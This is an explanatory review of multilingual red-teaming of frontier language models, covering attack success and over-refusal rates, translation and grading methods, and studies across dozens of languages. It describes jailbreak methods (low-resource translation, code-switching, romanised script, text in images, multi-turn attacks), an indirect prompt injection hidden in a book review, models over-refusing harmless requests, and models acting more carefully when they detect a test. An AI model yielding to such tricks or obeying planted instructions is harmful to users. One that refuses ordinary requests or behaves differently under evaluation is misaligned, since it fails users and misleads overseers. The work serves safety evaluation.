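# Multilingual red-teaming of frontier language models under contextual uncertainty

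## What testing across languages involves and why deployment context is uncertain

Multilingual red-teaming is testing an AI language model in several languages by deliberately trying to make it fail. Large language models produce text in reply to a written prompt and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Developers offer the same model all over the world but do most of their safety work in English. Testers use Hindi, Yoruba or a mixture of languages to find failures that an English test would miss: harmful answers that the model would withhold in English, refusals of ordinary questions, and faulty reasoning.

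Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, defines red-teaming narrowly, as probing a deployed model with adversarial inputs to find prompts that cause unsafe output. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because those refusals fail users too.

### The basic terms in one example

A library might put a chatbot on its website and forbid it to reveal how detective novels end. This rule is a harmless stand-in for real prohibitions, which concern things like weapons and hate speech. The developer can enforce it with two kinds of safeguards, trained refusals and filters. In refusal training, the developer collects requests that the model should decline ("Who is the murderer in this book?"), pairs each with a polite refusal, and adjusts the model until it usually declines similar requests.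 A filter is a separate program that screens the user's question, the model's answer or both, and blocks anything resembling a spoiler.

A red-teamer now tries to get the ending out of the chatbot. She might ask outright, pose as the novelist or change languages. Suppose 100 such prompts in English produce the ending twice, and the same 100 in Yoruba produce it 30 times. The attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer, is then 2% in English and 30% in Yoruba. Prompts that differ only in the factor being tested, here the language, are called matched prompts.

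A chatbot that refused every question would score 0% on that measure but be useless, so the red-teamer also asks 100 harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones, such as "Who is the detective in this book?" If the chatbot declines 15 of them, its over-refusal rate is 15%. The two rates need to be read together. When Neuwinger and colleagues translated harmful prompts into dozens of languages, two openly downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B, each gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of them. But GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts, while Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

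One of the two evaluation exercises in Neuwinger and colleagues' work expands 200 English requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, which produce far too many answers for people to grade by hand in reasonable time. Testers therefore use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first model's answers. However, the judge may itself be weak in the language it is grading. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) note in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* that such judges often agree poorly with human graders, particularly in low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training.

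Even a correctly graded score can mislead. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a set of English requests and machine translations of them. Some asked for copyrighted song lyrics. The model reproduced lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it cannot write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Taken at face value, this result would make the model look better protected in Yoruba, so Gaikwad left the lyrics requests out of the reported figures. The library's chatbot could likewise fail to reveal its secret only because it did not understand the question.

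### Why a refusal may or may not carry over

A model learns languages and refusals at different stages of training. It first trains on a very large amount of text in many languages, with far more English than any other language. Refusal training comes later and uses a much smaller set of examples, also mostly in English. These examples don't cover every request in every language, so the model's behaviour in Yoruba depends on how well the refusals it learned in English generalize.

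There is some reason to expect a refusal learned in English to carry over to other languages. The model converts each prompt into a long series of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar numbers. If the numbers for the Yoruba question about the murderer are close to those for the English one, the refusal learned for the English question should apply to both. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite research in which multilingual models use English as an internal pivot, which would make this more likely.

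Problems arise when a model has seen enough of a language to answer a question but not enough to recognise that it should decline. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) examined the internal representations of one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Harmful and harmless requests formed clearly distinct groups in English, less distinct ones in Belarusian, and poorly separated ones in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. A model that does not distinguish the two groups internally has little basis for refusing harmful requests. Because the study covers a single mid-sized model, it is stronger evidence of how refusal can fail to transfer between languages than of how often it does.

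How well safety training transfers across languages seems to depend on model size. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 12 European languages, concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably from English, but that large models such as Llama-70B keep strong safety behaviour where smaller ones struggle. Transfer may also depend on what the training teaches. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) point out that training a model not to produce toxic or biased language can carry over well from one language to another, while refusal training does not. They list the reason for this difference as an open question.

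The effect of language varies by model, so an English score alone is a poor guide to other languages. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, whereas Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did worst in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 in English and across all four of the languages in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method). Because these scores are already at the maximum, harder prompts might still reveal a difference between languages.

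### Three kinds of contextual uncertainty

Deployment context means everything that surrounds a model in use: the users, the place and its laws, the product, the tools the model can operate and the instructions it has received. Contextual uncertainty means not knowing that context, and it affects both the people who run the tests and the model being tested.

Testers do much of their work before release, when they do not know who will use the model or in what products. Other companies may later build it into tutoring apps or clinic helplines that nobody anticipated. Yong and colleagues give the example of Llama 3. Meta's report on the model presents red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource, but others have since adapted it to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. Gaikwad calls the general problem the threat-model coverage gap, meaning the gap between the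 population testers considered when they listed possible harms and the population the system actually serves. Gaikwad compares it to the problem with pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for the people in the sample, but it did not reveal that the devices would miss dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

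Translating the test does not close this gap. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. An English health test, even if translated accurately into an Indian language, may omit the symptoms and care that Indian users want to know about. Gaikwad accepts that fixing problems in response to complaints is useful, but adds that the public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. Developers are therefore less likely to learn of harm to people whom that news does not cover.

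The model has no direct information about who is asking or where they are. Someone who asks in Spanish how old you must be to buy a beer could be in Madrid, where the answer is 18, or in Miami, where it is 21. The language narrows down the location only a little, and it doesn't settle what a word means. Yong and colleagues mention that "banana" is a fruit in most conversations but, in parts of South-East Asia, can be an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker considers too Westernised. The stakes are higher for some questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and computer-security dangers, an answer may be low-risk in most countries and still give an attacker meaningful help in a country with few controls on biological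 materials. A company that builds a product on the model can state the country and the audience in its standing instructions. A test without those instructions measures how the model responds when it has to guess both.

The model may also be unable to tell a test from a conversation with a real user. The ability to do so is called evaluation awareness, and Uppadhyay and colleagues mention in passing that AI agents have shown signs of it. If a model behaves more carefully whenever a conversation looks like a test, a low attack success rate is weaker evidence of how it will behave with the public. Local knowledge helps testers understand who the users are, and fuller instructions help the model do the same, but neither does much about a model that can tell it is being tested.

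### How thin the coverage is

In the broadest count of the research, Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with the word "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts. All came from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. After discarding the 28% unrelated to language model safety, they recorded which languages each paper covered. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. About half of the English-only papers did not mention that they had studied English. The keyword search will have missed papers that discuss topics such as toxicity without using either word in the abstract, but that seems unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold difference.

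Yong and colleagues also looked at what developers publish about their own models. Among the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, 24 came with a system report. Of these, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming. In a more recent audit of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues found multilingual safety results for four: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that such reporting remains uncommon, although the two samples differ and so cannot establish a trend. Developers may well run tests that they do not publish, but outsiders can assess only what is public.

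Low-resource languages receive the least safety testing. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 safety studies and judged that only 18 had meaningfully evaluated such languages. They searched only for publications in English and may have missed some local work, but they suspect that the true share is even lower. Test material is also scarce. Across 242 multilingual datasets, Uppadhyay and colleagues counted only about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, almost all in better-resourced languages.

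According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise in ten languages by safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. Even the 60 languages covered by Neuwinger and colleagues are less than 1% of the total. A few dozen languages would reach most of the world's internet users, so the gap matters less for ordinary use than for attacks, where someone with a translation program can pick any language the model understands. The Forum therefore proposes full testing for a set of priority languages, a minimum safety floor for low-resource ones, and testing of adversarial prompts in a wider range of languages.

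At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading AI companies signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes the second commitment as concerning the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Because effectiveness is not the same as safety, a company could plausibly keep this promise by testing translation or customer service without any red-teaming. Signatories can also choose their own evaluation methods. In *The Big Picture*, The Asia Group expects them to report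 progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment a "massive step forward" but worry that it could turn into a box-checking exercise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped binding agreements would follow.

Researchers draw different lessons from the testing so far. Some hold that safeguards are weaker outside English, especially in low-resource languages. Others answer that the gap depends on the model, and that some models' safeguards are weakest in English. Still others argue that the local setting matters as much as the language, since the same answer can be harmless in one country and dangerous in another. Some argue that testers should examine the whole product, including its filters, instructions and tools, rather than the model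 alone, because the product is what people outside laboratories use.

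## How testers write adversarial prompts in several languages

Red-teamers build multilingual tests in much the same way, even when they disagree about what the tests show. They choose a threat and a set of languages, write or translate the prompts, check the wording, pair each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, collect the model's answers and grade them. Their choices at these steps can change the attack success rate as much as the language does.

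### Choosing the threat and the languages

Testers begin with an intent, which is what an attacker wants, regardless of wording. For example, an attacker might want the library's chatbot to reveal who the murderer is. Many testers take intents from existing collections, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes that the standard collections, such as HarmBench and AdvBench, are entirely in English. They are unlikely to include a harm that matters only in Lagos or Jakarta unless someone adds it.

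The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to measure uplift for chemical, biological, nuclear and computer-security threats, which is how much further someone gets with the model than with the web searches, tools and expertise they already have. Testers need a separate baseline for each language. If the web has little on a subject in Javanese, an answer in Javanese may help its reader more than the same answer would help an English speaker.

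The Frontier Model Forum's plan sorts languages into three tiers. Priority languages would get a full evaluation, a second group would get a basic one, and low-resource languages would get the minimum safety floor with some targeted research. Developers would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, available data, and variety of language families and scripts.

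Adversarial tests need to include lower-priority languages because attackers can pick any language. Scottish Gaelic, for example, would rank low on most of the criteria for priority, but *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 98% of harmful prompts in Gaelic, compared with about 8% on average in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French. The study counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, so the 98% may include answers that would be no use to an attacker. Even so, a test limited to widely used languages would have missed the difference.

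Ready-made test sets are little help with low-resource languages. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed the datasets in 43 studies and found that 8% included a language from the least-resourced of six classes. Only 30% came with a clear statement that they contained adversarial prompts, so it is often hard to tell whether a dataset tests a model's resistance to attack or only how it handles plainly worded requests.

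### Five ways an attack can exploit language

The Frontier Model Forum describes five patterns of failure, and the library's chatbot can illustrate all of them. The simplest attack is to translate the forbidden question into a low-resource language, where the model has had the least refusal training. Code-switching means mixing languages in one message, such as asking the question in English with only the word "murderer" in Yoruba. A filter trained on text in one language at a time may miss the mixed message. An attacker can also change the script by typing a Hindi question in Latin letters. The model can still read the question, but a filter that looks for certain words in the usual Hindi script won't find them.

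Someone other than the user can hide adversarial instructions in text the model reads. For example, someone might add a Hindi sentence to an online book review, telling any chatbot that reads it to give away the ending. A library's chatbot opens the review while answering an ordinary question. Screening designed for English misses the sentence, and the chatbot follows the instruction. This matters most for models that browse the web or read files for users.

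The remaining pattern, cultural misreading, requires no trick in the prompt. Suppose readers in one country refer to a famous murderer by a nickname. Someone who uses the nickname in a question is asking for a spoiler, but a model or tester that doesn't recognize the nickname won't detect the problem.

A model's weakness to one form of prompt poorly predicts its weakness to another. Ifebi and colleagues took 385 harmful English prompts and gave each a harmless counterpart. They then put every prompt into four forms in 18 languages, making 55,440 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 15% of the harmful prompts in ordinary Hindi and 99% of them in Hindi written in Latin letters. For several languages that already use Latin letters, changing the script brought the rate close to zero. Code-switching was more consistent, working moderately well across all resource levels, although the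 attackers' language appeared only in the few words that made the request harmful. All three models in the study were small, and a confused reply to an odd spelling would count as a successful attack, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between forms.

In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) mixed about eight languages in each prompt. They started from MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that people had translated, not always correctly, into nine other languages. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each prompt and asked it to blend them into one message. English made up roughly a fifth of the resulting text. They then sent the blended prompts to ten models of the time.

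GPT-4o's own attack success rate was 13.7% in English, 21.0% in Javanese and 26.0% for the blends. Claude 3 Sonnet's rates were much lower, at 1.3% in English and 3.2% for the blends, and its highest was 13.4%, in Korean. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude had been trained on the prompts, most of which came from its developer, Anthropic. Their summary gives a figure of 46.7% more successful attacks with the blends than in English, but in their main results the rate about doubled or more for every model. The figure may be a mistake, since 46.7% is also the success rate against one model, Qwen 1.5 (7B).

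Hardly anyone writes in eight languages at once, so these prompts are a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary use. But bilingual people do mix two languages, and Yoo and colleagues found that two-language blends also succeeded more often than prompts in a single language. The success rate rose as they added languages, and low-resource languages raised it most. This happened even though the models understood the blended prompts less well. GPT-4o, for example, gave a relevant answer to 67% of the full blends, compared with 89% of the English prompts.

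### Translating prompts or writing them locally

Testers usually produce a prompt in another language by translating an intent written in English, which is cheap and gives them matched prompts across languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, estimated that GPT-5-mini could translate 2,113 test items into 11 languages for about $97. But a language model used as a translator may refuse to translate a harmful request because of its own refusal training.

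Al Sahili and colleagues recorded failures for two of the seven English test sets they translated. Of 6,820 intended translations, 978 failed the first checks. In earlier trials, some of the translators' outputs had looked like refusals, while others had broken formatting or left out parts of a conversation. The team sent the failed items to GPT-4o, which worked from the original English and repaired 392 of them. Later attempts repaired all but four of the rest. Dropping the 978 would have removed 14% of the two sets. If those had been mostly the most harmful requests, the other languages would have looked safer than English only because their tests were easier. Formatting checks also missed 274 "translations" across the whole collection that were still in English.

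A translator can also comply but soften the request. To check for this, Al Sahili and colleagues had another model, Gemma-3-12B, label each prompt harmful or harmless separately from its other versions. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless after translation. Much of this is probably the labeller's own inconsistency, because it matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts and did at most 3.5 points worse on the translations. When the same model was given each translation beside its source, it rated 99.6% as preserving the meaning that mattered, but model judges tend to be lenient in such comparisons. The share of translations that lost the original intent will remain unknown until bilingual people check a sample, and the team had not finished its human review of 165 translations.

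Neuwinger and colleagues avoid most translator refusals by removing the harmful words first. In the library's case, "Who is the murderer in this book?" becomes "Who is the ___ in this book?", which any model will translate. A second step fills the gap in the target language. The method also makes it easy to produce many versions of a request, since each request has three phrasings per language and each phrasing can take five fillings, for up to 15 harmful prompts. It suits only requests whose harm lies in a few replaceable words, so the team left out requests that depended on an accompanying document.

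Human translators may or may not be worth the expense, depending on how freely they can word the prompts. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine translations of the MultiJail prompts in Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali. Success rates on the first reply never differed by more than five percentage points. The gap was clearest in Bengali, the language with the fewest resources, where machine translation gave the lower rate. Yoo and colleagues found a similar effect when they built their mixed-language prompts from machine translations. The success rate fell from 26.0% to 23.5% for GPT-4o and from 29.5% to 22.7% for GPT-3.5. They suggest that human translators used slang and indirect expressions, while the machine's formal, direct wording was easier for a model to recognise as harmful.

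Human testers make a larger difference when they can adapt their prompts during a conversation. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that human red-teamers working in African languages drew harmful answers 75.8% of the time, against 59.8% for automatically translated prompts. In Afrikaans the figures were 89.4% and 69.4%. Because the human testers could adapt, better translation explains only part of the gap. The difference was not significant in Kiswahili, where the comparison relied on a single translator.

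Machine translation can also raise the rate. Translated text often keeps traces of its source, such as English word order or stiff phrasing, which linguists call translationese. Ifebi and colleagues exaggerated these traces by translating each prompt out of English, back into English and out again. Compared with a single translation, this raised the rate from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya-Expanse-8B. They think the new phrasing makes the harm harder for the model to detect. The repeated translation may also have made some prompts mild enough that the model was right to answer them, and only a native reader could tell which had happened.

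Even a perfect translation keeps the concerns of English speakers. Transcreation addresses this by also replacing a prompt's places, institutions and people with local equivalents. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) used both methods in seven African languages. They translated 100 harmful prompts with the Western details intact, then had native speakers adapt the same 100 to African settings. A prompt about online exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. Adapted prompts match the originals less closely, because adding a named institution makes a request more specific as well as more local. Testing every combination of language and setting can separate the effects of language and setting.

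Akinode and colleagues also collected 343 new prompts from people in Nigeria, who did not see the existing collection and so were less likely to imitate it. These contributors wrote in English, and native speakers of each language then translated and localised the prompts. The team discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The remaining prompts were therefore harder to refuse, so a high success rate on this set would not show that local authorship alone makes prompts more effective. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, which makes its score on this set difficult to compare with the others.

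Other projects start from local material or local people. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) describes a way to generate disinformation prompts from real fact-checks, so that the prompts reflect false claims already circulating in a place and can change as the claims do. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes a challenge in which participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, in English and in regional languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 350 participants found over 1,000 stereotypes in the regional languages. Such exercises find harms that no English list contains, but they make it hard to compare languages because each group asks different questions. Translated prompts make that comparison easier but miss local harms, so a thorough test needs both.

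### Checking the prompts and adding harmless twins

In back-translation, a second program translates the finished prompt back into English, and someone compares it with the original. This catches missing sentences, wrong names and reversed meanings, but not awkward wording. If a program translates "red herring" word for word into Yoruba, the phrase may come back as "red herring" and look correct, although a Yoruba reader would think it meant a fish. The second program can also introduce its own mistakes, which make a good translation look bad.

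For that reason, careful teams add native speakers as reviewers. In Akinode and colleagues' procedure, a program scores each machine translation from 0 to 1 and flags anything under 0.5 as low quality. Two native speakers per language then correct the text, and the lead author uses back-translation to check that the local adaptations are still there. *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes a simpler version for 280 prompts in Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati, in which student reviewers compared each translation with the English for meaning, cultural fit and adversarial structure. Adversarial structure matters because a translation that keeps the question but drops the trick, such as the red-teamer posing as a novelist, is no longer the same attack.

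Qualified reviewers are hard to find. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* describes human red-teamers for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin as particularly scarce. For the most dangerous subjects, the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers who are both fluent in the language and expert in biology, chemistry or computer security, and even fewer people qualify. Sensitive material could also leak through each additional translator, translation service or annotation platform, and export-control laws may restrict who can see it. Developers therefore have good reason to keep such prompts private, but outsiders then cannot check the translations.

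Each harmful prompt also needs a harmless twin that goes through the same translation and review. Testers use the twin to measure over-refusal and to check whether the model understood the language. If the model answers "Who is the detective in this book?" with a recipe, it probably didn't understand the harmful version either. Ifebi and colleagues used a language model to swap the harmful phrases for harmless ones. People then checked that each sentence kept its structure and length, because the tested model could otherwise use those differences to tell the two versions apart.

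Some twins are only partly harmless. A model should answer "Why is the ending so surprising?", for example, but without revealing the secret. Neuwinger and colleagues separate such questions from those that a model can answer in full, and use only the fully answerable ones to measure over-refusal. They also found that their native-speaking experts rejected many of the supposedly harmless prompts because a softened or fictional version of a harmful request can still read as harmful. Native speakers therefore need to review the twins as well as the harmful prompts.

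### Conversations and images

The tests described so far mostly send one message and grade one reply, but real attackers can keep talking. Singhania and colleagues automated a five-turn conversation. An attacking model writes an opening message in English, and a translation service translates it into another language, such as Japanese. The model under test replies in Japanese, and the service translates the reply into English. The attacking model then writes a follow-up on the same topic, and the cycle repeats. The attacking model works only in English, so the test doesn't depend on how well it writes Japanese.

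The tests covered seven languages and six models. With two small Llama models excluded because they performed badly throughout, the average success rate in English rose from 21% after one turn to 36% after five. In Japanese it rose from 34% to 62%. The paper's headline increase of 195% is from one turn in English (21%) to five turns in Japanese (62%), so it combines the effects of language and conversation length.

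Singhania and colleagues counted an attack as successful once any reply in the conversation was unsafe. The success rate therefore could not fall as the conversation continued, and some of its rise comes from having five chances instead of one. When a model refused the opening message, later messages succeeded in only 6.6% of conversations, compared with a 54.7% success rate overall. The first message seems to matter a great deal, perhaps because the refusal stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation.

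Testers can also use pictures to get around safeguards that developers built for text. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) presented harmful prompts in four ways: as text or as a picture of the text, with or without a standing instruction to ignore safeguards. They tested three models in English, German, Spanish, French, Czech, Slovenian and Valencian. To see whether the choice of prompts affected the result, they drew three separate samples of 140 prompts each. Each sample produced 11,760 conversations.

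GPT-4.1-mini gave harmful answers to 2% of the Slovenian prompts when they were text and 21% when they were pictures. In English, the rate rose only from 1% to 5%. The rate in German, a high-resource language, rose from 2% to 19%, although Derner and Batistič conclude that pictures are especially effective in lower-resource languages. For Llama 4 Scout, pictures lowered the English rate from 11% to 4%. These findings suggest that text results do not predict picture results in any language. Derner and Batistič speak all seven languages but only spot-checked the machine translations, so translation errors could account for some of the variation.

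*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) put more effort into translation and covered fewer languages. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios in US English, each with a text version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated the scenarios into Mexican Spanish, and a third reviewed the result. The team used human translators because translation programs tend to flatten idiom and commercial services may filter harmful material. Four models answered every prompt in both languages: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni. Nine native speakers per language then rated every answer in their language for harm, giving 52,272 ratings.

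Overall, attacks succeeded more often in English (27.8%) than in Spanish (22.6%). The success rate fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish for Pixtral Large and from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5, while it stayed at about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Qwen Omni it rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making Qwen Omni the most vulnerable model in Spanish instead of Pixtral Large. Different people rated the two languages, so stricter English-speaking raters could explain part of the overall gap, but a uniform difference in strictness could not reverse the order of Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

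The type of attack also mattered. Role-play, in which the prompt gives the model a character to act, had less than half the odds of success in Spanish that it had in English, while harmful images paired with innocent captions were more likely to succeed in Spanish. Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training tuned to the way English-speaking attackers phrase things. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a model trained to spot role-play in English should resist it better in English. They also mention that translated prompts may be less persuasive. This would explain why role-play worked less well in Spanish, but not why the image attacks worked better. Prompts written by Mexican red-teamers would be a good way to test it.

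### Sampling, grading and the cost of a test

A model usually picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. Ifebi and colleagues, Akinode and colleagues and several other teams switch the randomness off and collect one answer per prompt, which makes the test easy to repeat. But users of a real product normally get answers generated with the randomness on. If a prompt succeeds one time in ten under those conditions, testers who sample one answer will miss the problem 90% of the time, while those who sample ten will see it at least once about 65% of the time.

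The grader then needs labels that separate a safe answer from a confused one. Akinode and colleagues use three: refused, jailbroken (the answer does what the harmful request asked) and deflected (the answer neither refuses nor complies, usually because the model misunderstood). Without the third label, GPT-3.5's results could be mistaken for a collapse in safety. It refused 56% of prompts in English and 18% in the African languages, but the share of harmful answers changed only from 40% to 38%. Deflections rose from 4% to 44%, which accounts for the drop in refusals.

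A model may apologise and then supply the harmful details anyway, so Yoo and colleagues record refusal and harm separately. The threshold for harm also varies between studies. Ford and colleagues count anything above "not at all harmful" on a five-point scale as a successful attack, so their success rates include mildly harmful answers that a stricter threshold would exclude.

People who grade models' answers don't always agree on finer distinctions. In *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026), one person graded the answers to 170 requests in English and Portuguese, and a second regraded about a tenth of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was between 0.67 and 1 on whether an answer was appropriate, but between 0.36 and 0.74 on more detailed categories. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing such disagreement along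 with separate results for each language, script and type of harm.

Even a modest test produces many answers to grade. Suppose a team has 100 intents, gives each a harmless twin, and collects 10 answers to every prompt in each of 5 languages. A single model would then produce 100 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 10,000 answers. Grading them at one minute each would take one person about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Nine ratings per answer, as in the work of Ford and colleagues, would bring the total to 90,000 ratings. A judge model is far quicker, but its errors can vary by language.

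The 10,000 answers also contain less information than 10,000 independent answers would. Each language has 1,000 answers to harmful prompts, but they come from only 100 intents, and ten answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% would be about 3 percentage points. If all ten answers to each prompt had the same result, it would be about 10. Ford and colleagues found that the particular prompt explained more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did, which is a reason to favor more intents over more samples per prompt. The same 10,000 answers could cover 500 intents with two samples each, but if one of the five languages is English, the team would have 4,000 translations to check instead of 800.

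## The view that safeguards are weaker outside English

On this view, a model's safeguards usually protect English speakers best and get weaker as the amount of text available in a language falls. There are exceptions, such as Grok, which *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found to fail most often in English. Supporters hold that developers cause the usual pattern by doing most of their refusal training in English. If they are right, anyone with a free translation program can get around many refusals, and people who speak only Yoruba get less protection than English speakers.

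### Early results from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that translation into low-resource languages raised the share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Rates in better-resourced languages were much lower. A prompt counted toward the 79% if it worked in any one of the low-resource languages, so the attacker had several tries. Even so, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), this simple method did about as well as the best purpose-built attacks of the time.

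In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2024), Deng and colleagues, who built the MultiJail prompts, first tested 30 languages and found that unsafe answers were more common in languages with fewer resources. They then found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content, even when the user was not attacking the model.

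Also in 2024, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange tested five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* summarises their results as showing that attacks on two of the five, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, tended to succeed more often in less-resourced languages. The pattern was therefore already less uniform than the GPT-4 result had suggested. All of these models are now out of date, and developers have had time to train against the attacks.

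### Ten models in 79 languages

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure is the conditional bypass rate, which is the share of prompts answered safely in English that the same model answered unsafely after translation. Mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it stands to gain if developers believe the gap is large. Its *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study. The team took prompts from public collections, translated them with commercial software, had people check a sample and used an automatic grader. The 210,000 answers work out to about 266 prompts per language for each model.

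A conditional bypass rate reflects both how much translation weakens safeguards and ordinary randomness in a chatbot's responses. Suppose red-teamers send 1,000 requests for spoilers to two library chatbots, in English and in Yoruba. Chatbot A gives away the ending at random 10% of the time in every language. Chatbot B does so 2% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Yoruba.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
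|---|---|---|
| Safe in English but unsafe in Yoruba | 90 of 900 (10%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |
| Safe in Yoruba but unsafe in English | 90 of 900 (10%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |

Chatbot A has a conditional bypass rate of 10% but no language gap, because just as many of the prompts that were safe in Yoruba fail in English (bottom row). Chatbot B's two rates differ sharply, which is evidence of a gap. Migone's range of 21.9% to 44.4% therefore overstates the effect of translation by an unknown amount, unless the reverse rates are close to zero.

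Welo Data also reports how much the rate of unsafe answers differed between English and the low-resource languages, which partly answers this objection. The rate was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages for the worst-affected models, about 15 points higher for some others and 6 to 9 points higher for another group. Random failure would affect English equally, so it cannot explain these differences. But some models gave unsafe answers at high rates in every language, with an increase of less than 6 points over English. Such a model could have a high conditional bypass rate and almost no language gap.

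The conditional rate is also a poor basis for ranking models. Migone calculated it from the same answers using three versions of the condition, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

This can happen because the condition selects different prompts for different models. Suppose Model X answers 50 of 100 English prompts unsafely. The other 50 are probably easier to refuse, and it answers 10 of them unsafely in translation, a rate of 20%. Model Y answers all 100 safely in English and 30 unsafely in translation, a rate of 30%, so it looks worse. But if only 5 of those 30 are among the 50 prompts that both models answered safely in English, Model Y's rate on the shared prompts is 10%, half that of Model X.

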